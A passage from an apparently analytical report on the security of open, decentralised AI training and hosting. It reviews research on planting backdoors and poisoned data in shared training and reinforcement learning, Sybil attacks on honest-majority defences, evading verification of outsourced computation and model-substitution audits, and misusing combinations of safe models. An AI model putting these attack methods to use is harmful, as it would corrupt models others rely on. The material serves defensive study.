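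The second test relies on memorisation. The receivers collect phrases that the suspect adapter tends to produce, and each measures how much more likely a phrase becomes when the prompt shows it as an example. The likelihood rises a lot for a clean adapter that has never learned the phrase. It barely rises for an adapter trained to produce the phrase, because the phrase was already likely. Each receiver takes the same measurement on its own adapter and rejects the suspect if the suspect's increase is less than a tenth as large. In this test each receiver decides alone, so other participants can suggest phrases but can't outvote it.

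Each test caught about nine in ten of the attacker's updates, and together they caught all of them. They wrongly rejected at most 4.7 per cent of honest adapters. An attacker who knew the words used in the first test eventually learned to pass it, but the second test still caught the adapter. Biswas and colleagues didn't test an attacker who trained against the second one. Screening made the whole process three to four times slower.

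Both tests have the large drawback of looking only for refusals. The backdoor in the shipping company's contract assistant doesn't cause refusals, so both tests would probably miss it. Extending the second test to other kinds of answer seems possible in principle, but a memorised phrase is suspicious only if an honestly trained adapter wouldn't have learned it too. Standard contract wording would therefore cause many false alarms.

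### One person with many identities

CHORUS assumes that most of each participant's neighbours are honest. If a participant has three neighbours and two are attackers, that assumption fails. The experiments included up to three attackers among 16 participants, placed so that no honest participant had more than one as a neighbour.

On an anonymous network, nobody can tell whether two neighbours are different people. One person can therefore pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Suppose 15 honest participants join a network like this one, and one attacker registers five identities. If the software assigns neighbours at random, each honest participant has about a 15 per cent chance of getting at least two of the attacker's identities among its three neighbours, so on average this happens to two or three of the 15. An attacker that can choose its position in the network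 can do better.

Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, "perhaps using some identification". That would work for hospitals, but a permissionless network by definition can't require registration, so it has to make extra identities expensive instead.

Gauntlet does this fairly well because it doesn't accept updates from an identity that does no useful work. In the earlier run, it also rewarded participants according to the square of how far their score was above the lowest in the group. Someone who could score 10 points above the lowest with one identity, or 5 points above it with each of two, would receive 100 shares of the reward with one identity but only 50 in total with two. This discourages people who want to make money from using several identities, but a saboteur may accept a smaller reward.

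Covenant-72B accepted about 17 updates in an average round, so nine identities would have made a majority. At eight B200 processors each, an attacker would have needed 72 processors for as long as the attack lasted, which is more than most individuals could obtain but not more than a company or a government could. Planting a backdoor with poisoned documents might take far fewer identities than a majority.

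Identities were much cheaper in Pluralis-8B, where each required only one consumer graphics card. Each middle stage had four Pluralis machines and, if contributors were spread evenly, about 12 contributor machines. An attacker would need eight of those 16 places to break the honest majority that SENTINEL requires. Because the Authorizer assigned contributors to stages, getting eight places in one stage could take about 40 of the 60 contributor places. The company's own machines and its control over admission gave the run considerable protection, and a more open version would lose both.

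### Shared reinforcement learning

Participants can also share the work of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the software makes successful attempts more likely. They exchange written answers, as most of the machines in INTELLECT-2 did, instead of files of numbers. Written answers are easier to inspect, but attackers can exploit the way the method gives credit.

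In the version that Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied, the model produces a group of answers to each problem and a program scores them. Training then uses each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If four of 12 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.4. That advantage applies to every word in the answer, including words that didn't help make it correct. If an attacker submits correct answers that also contain an unwanted sentence, training makes the model more likely to produce that sentence too.

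Blagoev and colleagues trained four copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, one of them controlled by an attacker. Within about 40 rounds, the honest copies were adding an irrelevant phrase chosen by the attacker to nearly all their solutions to school mathematics problems. In another test, they learned to write that 2 + 2 = 5 about 90 per cent of the time when the sum came up. In a programming test, more than half of their programs loaded a software library that the attacker had picked and could later make harmful. Another attack more than doubled the length of the model's answers, which would make it more expensive to run.

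The attacker's share of the work mattered less when participants chose their own problems, because the attacker then supplied every answer in a group. When everyone answered the same problems, the attack failed if the malicious share was very low. A coordinator can therefore gain some protection by giving each problem to several participants.

Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, each participant checks whether its own copy of the model could plausibly have generated the answer, by requiring every token to be among the 50 most likely at that point. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the software library. It missed the false sum, because "5" was already a possible continuation for the model, and the long answers, because the model had generated them. The check also works only if all participants hold the same model.

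The other defence uses a separate model with 14 billion weights as a judge, which reads each answer and rejects suspicious ones. It also stopped the phrase and the library, and the honest models unlearned the false sum after about 50 rounds. But the long answers still got through, and the judge rejected about a quarter of good honest solutions. A larger judge accepted nearly all the honest solutions but missed 37 per cent of the solutions containing the phrase. None of the attackers tried to fool either defence, for instance by adding text to persuade the judge.

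### A trial with real attackers

The open question is whether a few malicious participants can backdoor a large model under the rules that open networks actually use. A laboratory could test this by continuing training from one of Covenant's intermediate copies with Gauntlet running. A thousand rounds would take about two weeks. The laboratory could own all the machines, about 160 B200s for 20 participants, and give a team of attackers control of one participant, then three, then nine.

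The attackers should know how Gauntlet works and choose their own triggers, including ordinary words. At least one backdoor should produce false answers rather than refusals or gibberish. The laboratory would also train a clean copy for comparison, put both models through Covenant's fine-tuning, and measure how often each trigger worked before and after. In a similar trial of a pipeline, the attackers would hold places at one middle stage from the start of pre-training, because Ersoy and colleagues tested only fine-tuning.

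Repeating the trial many times with a 72-billion-weight model would be too expensive, so most of the repeats would have to use a model with about one billion weights. Thirty failed attacks in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that such an attack succeeds less than one time in ten. A few full-size runs could then check whether the smaller model's results also hold for the larger one.

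If a single participant could plant a backdoor alone, making identities expensive would offer little protection, and the coordinator would have to rely on finding backdoors in the finished model. If attackers needed nine of the 20 places, the safety of the run would depend mainly on how much nine places cost. A network can set that cost through hardware requirements and deposits without asking for names.

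## Whether computation bought from strangers can be verified

A deposit deters cheating only if somebody can tell false work from real work. A supplier hired to train an adapter for 8,000 steps could stop after 800, or mix its own text into the training data, and the file it delivered would look much the same. Scoring updates by usefulness, as Gauntlet does, doesn't solve this problem, because an update can be useful even if the supplier didn't do the agreed work.

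A buyer can check the work by repeating some of it, hiring two suppliers and settling any disagreement between them, demanding a mathematical proof, or relying on a statement signed by the supplier's hardware. These checks require anywhere from a few per cent of the original computation to thousands of times as much.

### Repeating some of the work

For this check, the supplier saves copies of the weights during training, along with the text and random settings for each step. The buyer picks steps at random, reruns each one from the saved weights and compares the results. If the buyer reruns 1 per cent of the steps,

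chance of catching a supplier who faked k steps = 1 − 0.99^k

The chance of catching a supplier is 95 per cent if it fakes 300 steps but only about 10 per cent if it fakes ten. Spot checks therefore work well against suppliers who fake steps to save work, since faking ten saves almost nothing. They work less well against sabotage, which may take only a few bad steps.

Even honest reruns of a computation often fail to match exactly, because computers round their results. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which the chip rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and different types of GPU split them differently. The resulting differences can grow until the model chooses a different word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al.,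 2025) cites a test in which the same model, given one prompt 1,000 times, produced 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the most likely word.

The buyer can tolerate small differences, but a saboteur may be able to hide a change within that tolerance. The alternative is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes RepOps, software from Gensyn that does this. On an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, it made training a Llama model with one billion weights take 67 per cent longer. Fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights took 126 per cent longer. RepOps worked only on a single GPU and with 32-bit numbers. Developers commonly use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, so the slowdown compared with normal practice would be larger.

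Spot checks would have suited Covenant-72B fairly well because the system assigned each participant its text. Rerunning one of the roughly 17 accepted updates in each round would have added about 6 per cent to the computation. A participant who spread poisoned documents over 100 rounds would almost certainly have been checked, but one who put them all into a single round would have had a 94 per cent chance of avoiding a check. The checker would also have needed whatever the participant had held back from earlier updates. Because a rerun takes about as long as the original work, the bad update would already have entered the shared weights, and Covenant would have had to return to an earlier copy of the model. Spot checks would have been useless for Teutonic because its participants never agreed to follow a particular procedure.

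### Two suppliers and a referee

Verde, Gensyn's system for settling disputes, lets a buyer with little computing power check a long training job. The buyer gives the same job to two suppliers. If they return identical weights, the buyer accepts the result. If the weights differ, at least one supplier is wrong, and a referee (who can be the buyer) looks for the first point where the suppliers' work diverged.

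Suppose the job has 8,000 steps. Each supplier saves its weights every 400 steps and sends the referee a digital fingerprint of each copy. If the fingerprints agree at step 2,400 but differ at step 2,800, both suppliers rerun those 400 steps and fingerprint the weights every 20 steps. They then rerun the 20 steps in which the first difference appears and fingerprint the weights after each step. This narrows the dispute to a single step and requires each supplier to repeat about 5 per cent of its work.

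A training step consists of many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each supplier sends fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation where the suppliers differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the model's design. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to an earlier result that both accepted. If only the outputs differ, the referee reruns that one operation. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

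The buyer pays for the whole job twice, and the suppliers must use reproducible arithmetic so that honest results match exactly. That arithmetic carries a 67 per cent penalty for the small Llama model, so the total is about 3.3 times the cost of an unchecked job.

Verde guarantees the right answer if at least one of the suppliers running a job is honest. On an anonymous market, however, one person may own all the accounts the buyer picks. If those accounts return the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to examine. An attacker who controls 20 per cent of the accounts will own both of two picked at random about 4 per cent of the time. Adding a third supplier cuts this to 0.8 per cent but raises the bill by half.

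### Mathematical proof

A cryptographic proof needs only one supplier, which doesn't have to be honest. The supplier first rewrites the model's operations as equations between whole numbers, because proof systems can't use ordinary rounded decimals. It then publishes short fingerprints of the weights and data, so that it can't change them later, and answers a series of random challenges about the equations. It can answer them all if it did the calculation, but will almost certainly fail if it made up the result. The method can also keep the weights and data private.

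Checking such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes far longer than the computation it proves. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured proving times for Llama models with 7 billion weights. Proving the work of one layer took 249 to 341 times as long as running it, and proving one step of adapter training took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself.

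These ratios are less of an obstacle for small jobs. A fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens took about 0.02 seconds to run and just over four minutes to prove. A thousand such steps would take 23 seconds to run and about 70 hours to prove, which a shipping company might accept for an adapter it will use for years. If pre-training carried even the lower overhead, proving the 40 days of work on Pluralis-8B would take the same machines more than 500 years.

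Proofs for running a finished model are closer to practical use. Xia and colleagues list an industrial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100. An older system on the list takes about 0.39 seconds per token, roughly 20 times as long, for a model less than half the size. They warn that the comparison is rough because the systems differ in security settings and hardware.

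A proof covers only what its equations include. In one version of a prover that Xia and colleagues worked with, altering the weights alone did not make the check fail, because the code never tied the weights' values to the claim. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a design with a much fuller claim, in which the proof fails if the trainer uses an example from outside the approved data, skips or reorders updates, changes the training settings or exceeds a quota in the agreed policy.

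### Statements signed by hardware

Attestation is much faster than proving every calculation because the chip only certifies which program was loaded. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the supplier loads the training program into the chip's sealed area, the chip takes a fingerprint of it. The buyer sends a new random number, so that the supplier can't reuse an old signature, and the chip signs the number together with the fingerprint. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprint against that of the agreed program.

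The buyer has to trust the manufacturer and the design of the sealed area, and also that nobody has extracted the key. In 2025 security researchers showed that people with physical access to some widely used server processors could extract signing keys with inexpensive equipment. Anyone with such a key can sign a statement that a program ran when it did not. A large cloud company can keep strangers away from its servers, but the weakness is serious when an anonymous supplier owns the machine and can open it.

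Ansari argues that hardware used to enforce AI rules should aim to reveal tampering, since preventing it completely is unrealistic. Nuclear inspection works this way, with seals that alert inspectors when broken. The approach works for data centres that inspectors can visit, but they don't know where to find an anonymous supplier. Ansari also ranks chips that would measure their own training work among the least mature proposals, citing an estimate of up to four years for development and another four for wide adoption.

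Most consumer graphics cards can't produce these statements, so for most contributors to Pluralis-8B, the software check that Avraham and colleagues describe had to rely on what the contributors' own computers reported.

### Which data produced a model

The buyer of a finished model can't watch the training, so they need a record that the trainer couldn't have invented afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem proof of training data. In its method, the trainer gives a checker the data, the code and a series of saved weights, and the checker looks for signs that the training didn't happen as described.

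The trainer must first calculate a fingerprint of the entire dataset and use it to set both the random starting weights and the order of the text. Changing a single character would change the whole order. The trainer therefore can't easily work backwards from a finished model to an innocent dataset that could have produced it.

Models briefly memorise their most recent training data, so after each stretch of training, the loss on text from that stretch is unusually low compared with the loss on other text. The checker then tests 1 per cent of the data to see whether these dips occur where the training record implies they should. It also looks for sudden jumps in the weights and reruns any suspicious stretches. The tests take about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training, not counting the reruns.

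Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. The tests detected records that joined two separate training runs and records with invented weights in the middle. They could also detect when a stretch of training left out as little as 5 per cent of the declared text.

Additions are much harder to find because the checker can't test the model's memory of text the checker has never seen. Rerunning part of the training can reveal that the trainer added something, but only if the checker chooses the right part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't detect inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training text during training.

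*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses additions by keeping the record during training. At every step, the software stores fingerprints of the weights and the text, and signs each entry together with the one before it. It also reruns a random 1 per cent of steps during training, and anyone can check the finished record with little computation. For a model with two billion weights on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

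The software almost always detected added text in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. However, Liu and Sharma spread this text evenly through training. If an attacker could fit the poison into ten steps, the formula for spot checks suggests it would go undetected about nine times in ten.

The bigger concern is that the program that signs the record runs on the trainer's own computer. The program's code is scrambled to make it hard to understand, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. A cryptographic proof could replace that assumption but would cost much more. A trainer can currently give good evidence about most of the data it used, but no affordable method proves to a suspicious buyer that the trainer added nothing else.

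### How large a deposit must be

Checking every job is expensive, so networks combine occasional checks with deposits. Suppose faking a job saves a supplier $100 and checks catch 5 per cent of fakes. A supplier caught faking loses its deposit and nothing more. Its expected gain from faking is

0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × deposit

Honesty pays only if the deposit exceeds 0.95 × $100 ÷ 0.05, which is $1,900. If an outsider offers the supplier $1 million for successful sabotage, the deposit must exceed $19 million.

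| Share of fakes caught | Deposit if faking saves $100 | Deposit if sabotage pays $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9,900 | $99 million |
| 5% | $1,900 | $19 million |
| 50% | $100 | $1 million |
| 95% | about $5 | about $53,000 |

Prime Intellect used random checks and penalties in its INTELLECT-2 run. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), the suppliers didn't know which batches of answers the validators would check, so they had a reason to do every batch honestly. This works well when cheating would save a supplier only a little on electricity or GPU rental.

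Sabotage is also harder to deter because a saboteur can confine the damage to a few steps, which lowers the chance of getting caught and raises the deposit required. Large deposits, in turn, put honest suppliers at risk if checks sometimes fail honest work. If that happened to one honest job in 10,000, a supplier with $1,900 at stake would expect to lose 19 cents per job, but one with $19 million at stake would expect to lose $1,900. Nobody would accept that expected loss on a job that earns a few hundred dollars.

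### Hosts that swap the model

The host of the shipping company's contract assistant could save money by answering with a smaller model or by compressing the weights.

Some sellers appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied resellers of access to commercial models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose customers are often in countries where the developers don't sell. They found 17 such services, 15 of them run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity. They tested eight models from each of three popular services. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On one set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent and the resellers' versions about 37 per cent. Zhang and colleagues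 caution that a failed test is evidence of substitution but not proof, and three popular services can't represent the whole market.

Customers can check open-weight models more thoroughly because they can run a copy themselves. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-2. After every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. This is much faster than generating the text because the checker can process all the tokens at once. Honest hosts with different GPUs still produce similar records because rounding affects the largest activations least.

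The checker rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 values differ substantially. In the tests, records from honest hosts never had more than 28 such values, while records from hosts that had secretly altered the prompt always had at least 67. TOPLOC also distinguished four different models without error. But Ong and colleagues say it may miss slight fine-tuning and can't reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation on mixed hardware. A host could also write the answer with a cheaper model and pass the text through the advertised one to produce a valid record.

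Karvonen and colleagues address that last trick by having the host and the checker agree on the random numbers used to choose each word. The checker can then work out which words the advertised model would have chosen. When the host is honest, more than 98 per cent of the words match, so the checker can soon detect a cheaper model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored above 0.999 at detecting weights compressed to 4 bits, using no more than 300 tokens of output. It was less accurate at detecting a slight change in the randomness setting when honest hosts used different types of GPU.

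When a host won't cooperate, the customer can check only the answers it returns. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a check that sends each question to the host only once, so the audit looks like normal use. The paper also notes that hosts can evade audits by swapping the model for only some requests. The company TokenRhythm Technologies designed a test for this case in *API-TAIL* (2026). It measures how unlikely each answer is under the customer's own copy of the model, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that remain very unlikely.

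With 200 questions, which cost less than 16 cents to send, *API-TAIL*'s test wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 6.9 per cent of the time across 26 services. When a host swapped the model for a tenth of requests, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. The older rank-based test caught none of these swaps in the two set-ups where *API-TAIL* compared the two tests. But *API-TAIL*'s test failed almost completely in one set-up, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model running on its developer's own platform. Even with 400 questions, it didn't detect a host that used this substitute for a tenth of requests.

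### Faithful work on unsafe data

All these methods check whether a supplier ran the agreed program on the agreed input, but not whether either was safe. If the agreed training text contains 250 poisoned documents, a supplier can train on it faithfully, pass every check and deliver a model with a backdoor. Similarly, a host that runs the shipping company's assistant exactly as instructed will reproduce the assistant's false statements about who pays for delays.

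The best reply is that an accurate record makes later investigation possible. If somebody discovers the poisoned documents a year after training, an investigator could search records like Liu and Sharma's for that text to identify the affected models and clear the others without retraining any. A network could also hold suppliers' deposits for a year or two and confiscate them from accounts that supplied the poisoned documents.

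This reply is persuasive for poisoned data that people eventually recognise. It is weaker for data like the lists of numbers that made a model prefer owls, since an investigator wouldn't know what to ask about. The account owner may also have withdrawn the deposit long before anyone finds the fault.

### Trials at full scale

Nobody has shown that these checks work on a run the size of Covenant-72B. Liu and Sharma's largest test used two GPUs, while the organisers of Covenant-72B expected each participant to supply eight GPUs. A useful trial would continue training a 72-billion-weight model with about 20 participants on mixed hardware and rerun a random 5 per cent of their updates. Attackers who knew the permitted rounding differences would submit some of the updates, and in some cases they would put all the poison into a single round.

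The organisers should publish the added cost, the share of bad updates that passed a rerun and the share of honest updates that failed one. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that reruns wrongly reject fewer than one honest update in 10,000 would take about 30,000 honest reruns without an error, so most would have to use smaller models. If the checks added less than a quarter to the cost of training and attackers could rarely hide poison within the rounding differences, an open network could afford to rely on them. If attackers often succeeded, networks would need exactly reproducible arithmetic, which would mean extending software like RepOps to 16-bit numbers and many GPUs.

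Progress in cryptographic proof is best measured by how much computation it takes to prove a training step. If that amount halved every year, it would take about 12 years to fall from 5,000 times the computation of the step itself to the same amount. Attestation needs a different trial, in which attackers receive the machines and report how much they spend to extract a key. If extracting a key cost $10,000, a signed statement would deter a supplier hoping to save $100 but not one whom an outsider had offered $1 million.

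## Whether anyone can see and test the whole model

Even if every supplier in a training run did exactly the work it sold, somebody would still have to test whether the finished model could help a novice make a weapon or break into a company's network. That test requires the complete model, and when strangers build a model together, some of them may see only their own part.

### Who sees what

The tables below show what each party could see in the two large runs. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferred from how the systems worked, and the rest come from the technical reports by Lidin and colleagues and by Avraham and colleagues. Both runs used public collections of text, so the publisher of the text takes the place of a data seller.

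| Covenant-72B | Training data | Updates | Full weights | Outputs | Suppliers' identities | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the text | Its own files | No* | After release | After release* | No* | No* |
| Participant with a full copy | Its assigned files | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Blockchain IDs | No* |
| Validator | Samples | Yes | Yes* | Loss on samples | Blockchain IDs | No* |
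| Coordinator and fine-tuner (both Covenant AI) | All the assigned text | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Blockchain IDs | No* |
| Host | Published description* | No* | Yes* | Yes* | Covenant AI only* | Its customers' requests* |
| Deployer | Published description* | No* | If it downloads them* | Yes* | Covenant AI and the host* | Its own product* |
| Regulator | Published description* | No* | After release | After release* | Covenant AI; others by legal order* | No* |

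| Pluralis-8B | Training data | Updates | Full weights | Outputs | Suppliers' identities | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the text | Its own files | No* | No* | Published scores | No* | None reported |
| Contributor with one stage | The public collection | Averages for its own stage | One stage of seven | Published scores | Credentials of machines it connects to | None reported |
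| Coordinator (Pluralis), which also did a validator's checks | All of it | Contributors' weights, in slices | Yes* | Yes* | Accounts and internet addresses | None reported |
| Fine-tuner, host, deployer | No such party | – | – | – | – | – |
| Regulator | Published description* | No* | Only through Pluralis* | Published scores | Only through Pluralis* | None reported |

The training-data column for Covenant-72B lists only the text Covenant assigned, since participants could secretly add their own. Pluralis had better control over its training data because it decided which files the trainer programs read, and contributors only did calculations on the results.

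Pluralis saw much less of the contributors' machines. Once it had admitted a machine, it couldn't log in or query it, so it relied on figures the machine reported and on a shared directory where all the machines published their status. It could also have compared the weights that contributors sent in for averaging with those on its own machines at the same stage. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 operators of contributor machines and write that many are personally unknown to the team.

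Hosts see the most of how people use a model, but they may not be able to tell which requests belong together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people seeking remote jobs under false identities, who ask for a cover letter in one conversation and interview answers in another. Each request looks ordinary, so the provider has to examine requests from several accounts together. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), this method fails when honest customers also arrive through new accounts that the provider can't tell apart from an attacker's. The provider then can't block more attacks without blocking more honest customers. A hosting market that lets customers stay anonymous is likely to have this problem.

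### Whether Pluralis held the whole model

Pluralis' own machines and storage together held the full weights, since they covered every stage, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses them. They also analyse saved copies of the weights from both the first stage and a middle one. The public dashboard showed the model's accuracy on standard benchmarks during training, and measuring that accuracy requires running questions through all seven stages.

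Two problems would have slightly complicated joining the stages, but neither would have stopped Pluralis from assembling a working model. Copies of the same stage differed slightly between rounds of averaging, so the company would have had to choose one copy of each stage or average them. The stages' step counts also drifted apart, by up to 540 steps out of 60,000, but this was mostly a bookkeeping difference because every stage had processed the same text.

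Contributors could not have done the same, because even one who kept rejoining until they had copied every middle stage would have lacked the first and last stages.

Pluralis had everything it needed to examine and test the model at any point in the run, and was already scoring it on ordinary benchmarks.

### Who could find a fault

The deployer is often in the best position to notice a backdoor, but usually notices too late. The shipping company uses real port names, knows what its contracts say, and will hear from customers who paid the wrong party. Its host may process more inputs that contain the trigger but doesn't know the right answers.

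Before release, Covenant AI, its validator and every participant in Covenant-72B had both the updates and the complete model. Any of them could have run a backdoor scanner, though it might have missed some backdoors. A contributor to Pluralis-8B held four blocks from the middle of the model and couldn't generate answers with those blocks alone.

A fine-tuner who combines other people's adapters can make some simple checks. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked whether public adapters matched the base model and whether they changed it noticeably. One adapter did almost nothing, with changes 50 to 800 times smaller than those of the four that passed. In another set, two of four adapters were made for an earlier version of the base model. These checks take little effort and are worth making, but they catch mistakes rather than sabotage, since a competent attacker would build an adapter for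 the right version.

To find a dangerous ability, a tester must be able to run the complete model and preferably retrain it. Every participant in Covenant-72B could have done this during training, and anyone can do it now. Only Pluralis could have done it for Pluralis-8B, so a regulator would have had to ask the company for access. Hosts and deployers can also run such tests, but they have little reason to look for abilities outside their own business, such as knowledge of pathogens in an assistant that answers questions about shipping contracts.

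### What a test needs

Users can train an open model to stop refusing, so a tester has to do the same before measuring what it can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models, fine-tuning them for harmful tasks in biology and cybersecurity and then measuring the result. The fine-tuning improved performance, especially in biology, so testing only the original weights would have understated what a determined user could get from them. The fine-tuned model still performed below OpenAI's closed model o3 on average, and its cybersecurity abilities stayed well below the level that OpenAI classes as high risk.

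The tasks must also be too hard for weak models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* points out that fairly weak models can solve many existing test questions. Those questions can't measure how much a strong model helps an attacker, who could have used a weak one instead.

Computing power is probably the cheapest part of testing. By the usual estimate, retraining Covenant-72B on 100 million tokens would take 6 × 72.7 billion × 100 million, or about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one eleven-thousandth of the original training. The eight processors that a single Covenant participant was expected to supply could do it in under two hours, even at a third of their rated speed. Expertise costs far more, because somebody has to write questions whose answers aren't already on the internet, and biologists or security specialists have to judge whether the model's answers would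 work.

Neither project's technical report contains a safety evaluation. Lidin and colleagues tested the chat version of Covenant-72B on 13 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and printed sample answers on subjects such as logic puzzles and moving house. The model did best against its peers at following instructions, scoring 64.7 to the 45.5 of K2's chat version. They list no fine-tuning data meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, though the public conversations they used may contain some refusals. Avraham and colleagues report training loss, speed and reliability.

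The omission probably did little harm, because Covenant-72B is about as capable as models from 2023 and Pluralis-8B is much smaller. But a run organised the same way could also produce a far more capable model without anyone being responsible for testing it.

### When to test again

A single test at release would miss a good deal. The organisers could also test the model during training each time the total computation doubles, or about seven times between the first 1 per cent and the end. They should also test after changing the data. Covenant-72B's late gain on exam questions came in little more than the last 1 per cent of its training, after the team switched to higher-quality text. If the team had tested only when computation doubled, the switch would have come after the second-to-last test, and the final test could not have separated its effect from that of the previous months of training.

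A model needs to be tested again after fine-tuning, as gpt-oss demonstrates, and after it is given tools. A model that can describe an attack on a network may be able to carry one out once it has a command line and an internet connection. Marketplaces now offer add-ons, called skills, that package instructions and programs for AI agents. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Runaway Reaction* that skills which each pass a security check can produce harmful behaviour when an agent uses them together. An agent with 20 skills could in principle use any of about a million combinations, so nobody can test them all in advance. The company that installs the skills can at least test the set it has chosen, and test again when it adds one.

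Test results can also go out of date even if the model hasn't changed, because someone else may release another model that makes the first one more dangerous.

### Safe parts in unsafe combinations

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a capable model that refused harmful requests, and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that often didn't refuse. One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw, across 300 combinations of program and flaw.

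Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Claude alone never succeeded, and Llama alone succeeded about 3 per cent of the time at best. Jones and colleagues also split the task and gave both parts to the same model. This hardly helped either model, so the gain came from combining the two.

That pair showed the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another of the weaker models, succeeded 24 per cent of the time alone and 50 per cent with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25 to 31 per cent, and Llama 2 13B reached just 4 per cent with help. An AI model, GPT-4, judged the programs, and Claude 3 Opus had helped to write the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. All these models are now old, and the figures matter less than the general result that success tended to rise as either model improved. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing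 combinations for as long as a model is in use.

An anonymous supply chain makes such pairs easy to assemble. A seller might offer an adapter that stops a small open model from refusing harmful requests. Separate tests would show that the small model is too weak to do much damage and that a large company's model refuses such requests, and neither supplier would see the other's part of the work.

People can also combine models during training. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, fine-tuned open models on harmless answers from a leading model with strong safeguards. In hazardous chemistry, this closed about 40 per cent of the capability gap between the open model and a leading model without restrictions. The effect was larger when the safeguarded model was more capable and when more of its answers were used. A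 provider that checks each answer for danger wouldn't notice this, because each answer is harmless on its own.

Parts that each pass a safety test can still be unsafe together. Suppose a forbidden result requires two abilities, one agent has only the first, and another has only the second. Each agent alone passes a test for the forbidden result, but the pair fails it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) turns this example into a formal proof that checking parts separately can't guarantee the whole is safe, though only experiments can measure how often real systems fail this way. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for groups of agents. A monitor that could read everything the agents read would make the problem easier, but in practice the agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety checks.

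*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and argues that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, including the people who use it. It criticises the International AI Safety Report for defining a system as models plus technical components such as filters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes claims about a safe component as little more than "technical artifice" if they leave out how people will use it. This view is right about claims of safety but too dismissive of tests on components. If a scanner finds a backdoor in an adapter, the company shipping the model should reject the adapter however it planned to use it. The company would still need to test the whole system if the adapter passed.

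### What open weights allow

Outsiders can test Covenant-72B without anyone's permission. They can retrain it, examine its activations and run as many queries as their computing budget allows. Covenant AI also released intermediate copies, so a tester who finds a worrying ability can check the earlier copies to see when it appeared. Outside testers of a closed model usually see only its answers, and the developer sets the terms of access and can withdraw it. Because of this difference in access, an openly released model built by strangers can be easier to test thoroughly than a closed one from a large company.

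However, a model that anyone is free to test may still go untested. Volunteers and academics prefer famous models, and most lack the specialists that a biology test needs. If the weights are released only when training ends, testers also can't start until the model is available to people who want to misuse it.

The argument doesn't cover networks that hide the weights to charge for access. Long and colleagues concede that their design could also help people run harmful services without forensic analysis. Testers could still query a model with hidden weights, and the participants could agree to retrain a temporary copy inside the network for a worst-case test. But many of them would have to lend their machines for a test that might reduce their income.

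### Who pays and who acts

Suppose a thorough set of tests costs €500,000 and 1,000 businesses use the model. If the results are worth €1,000 to each business, the tests are worth €1 million in total, but no single business would pay for them. Each would rather wait for another to pay.

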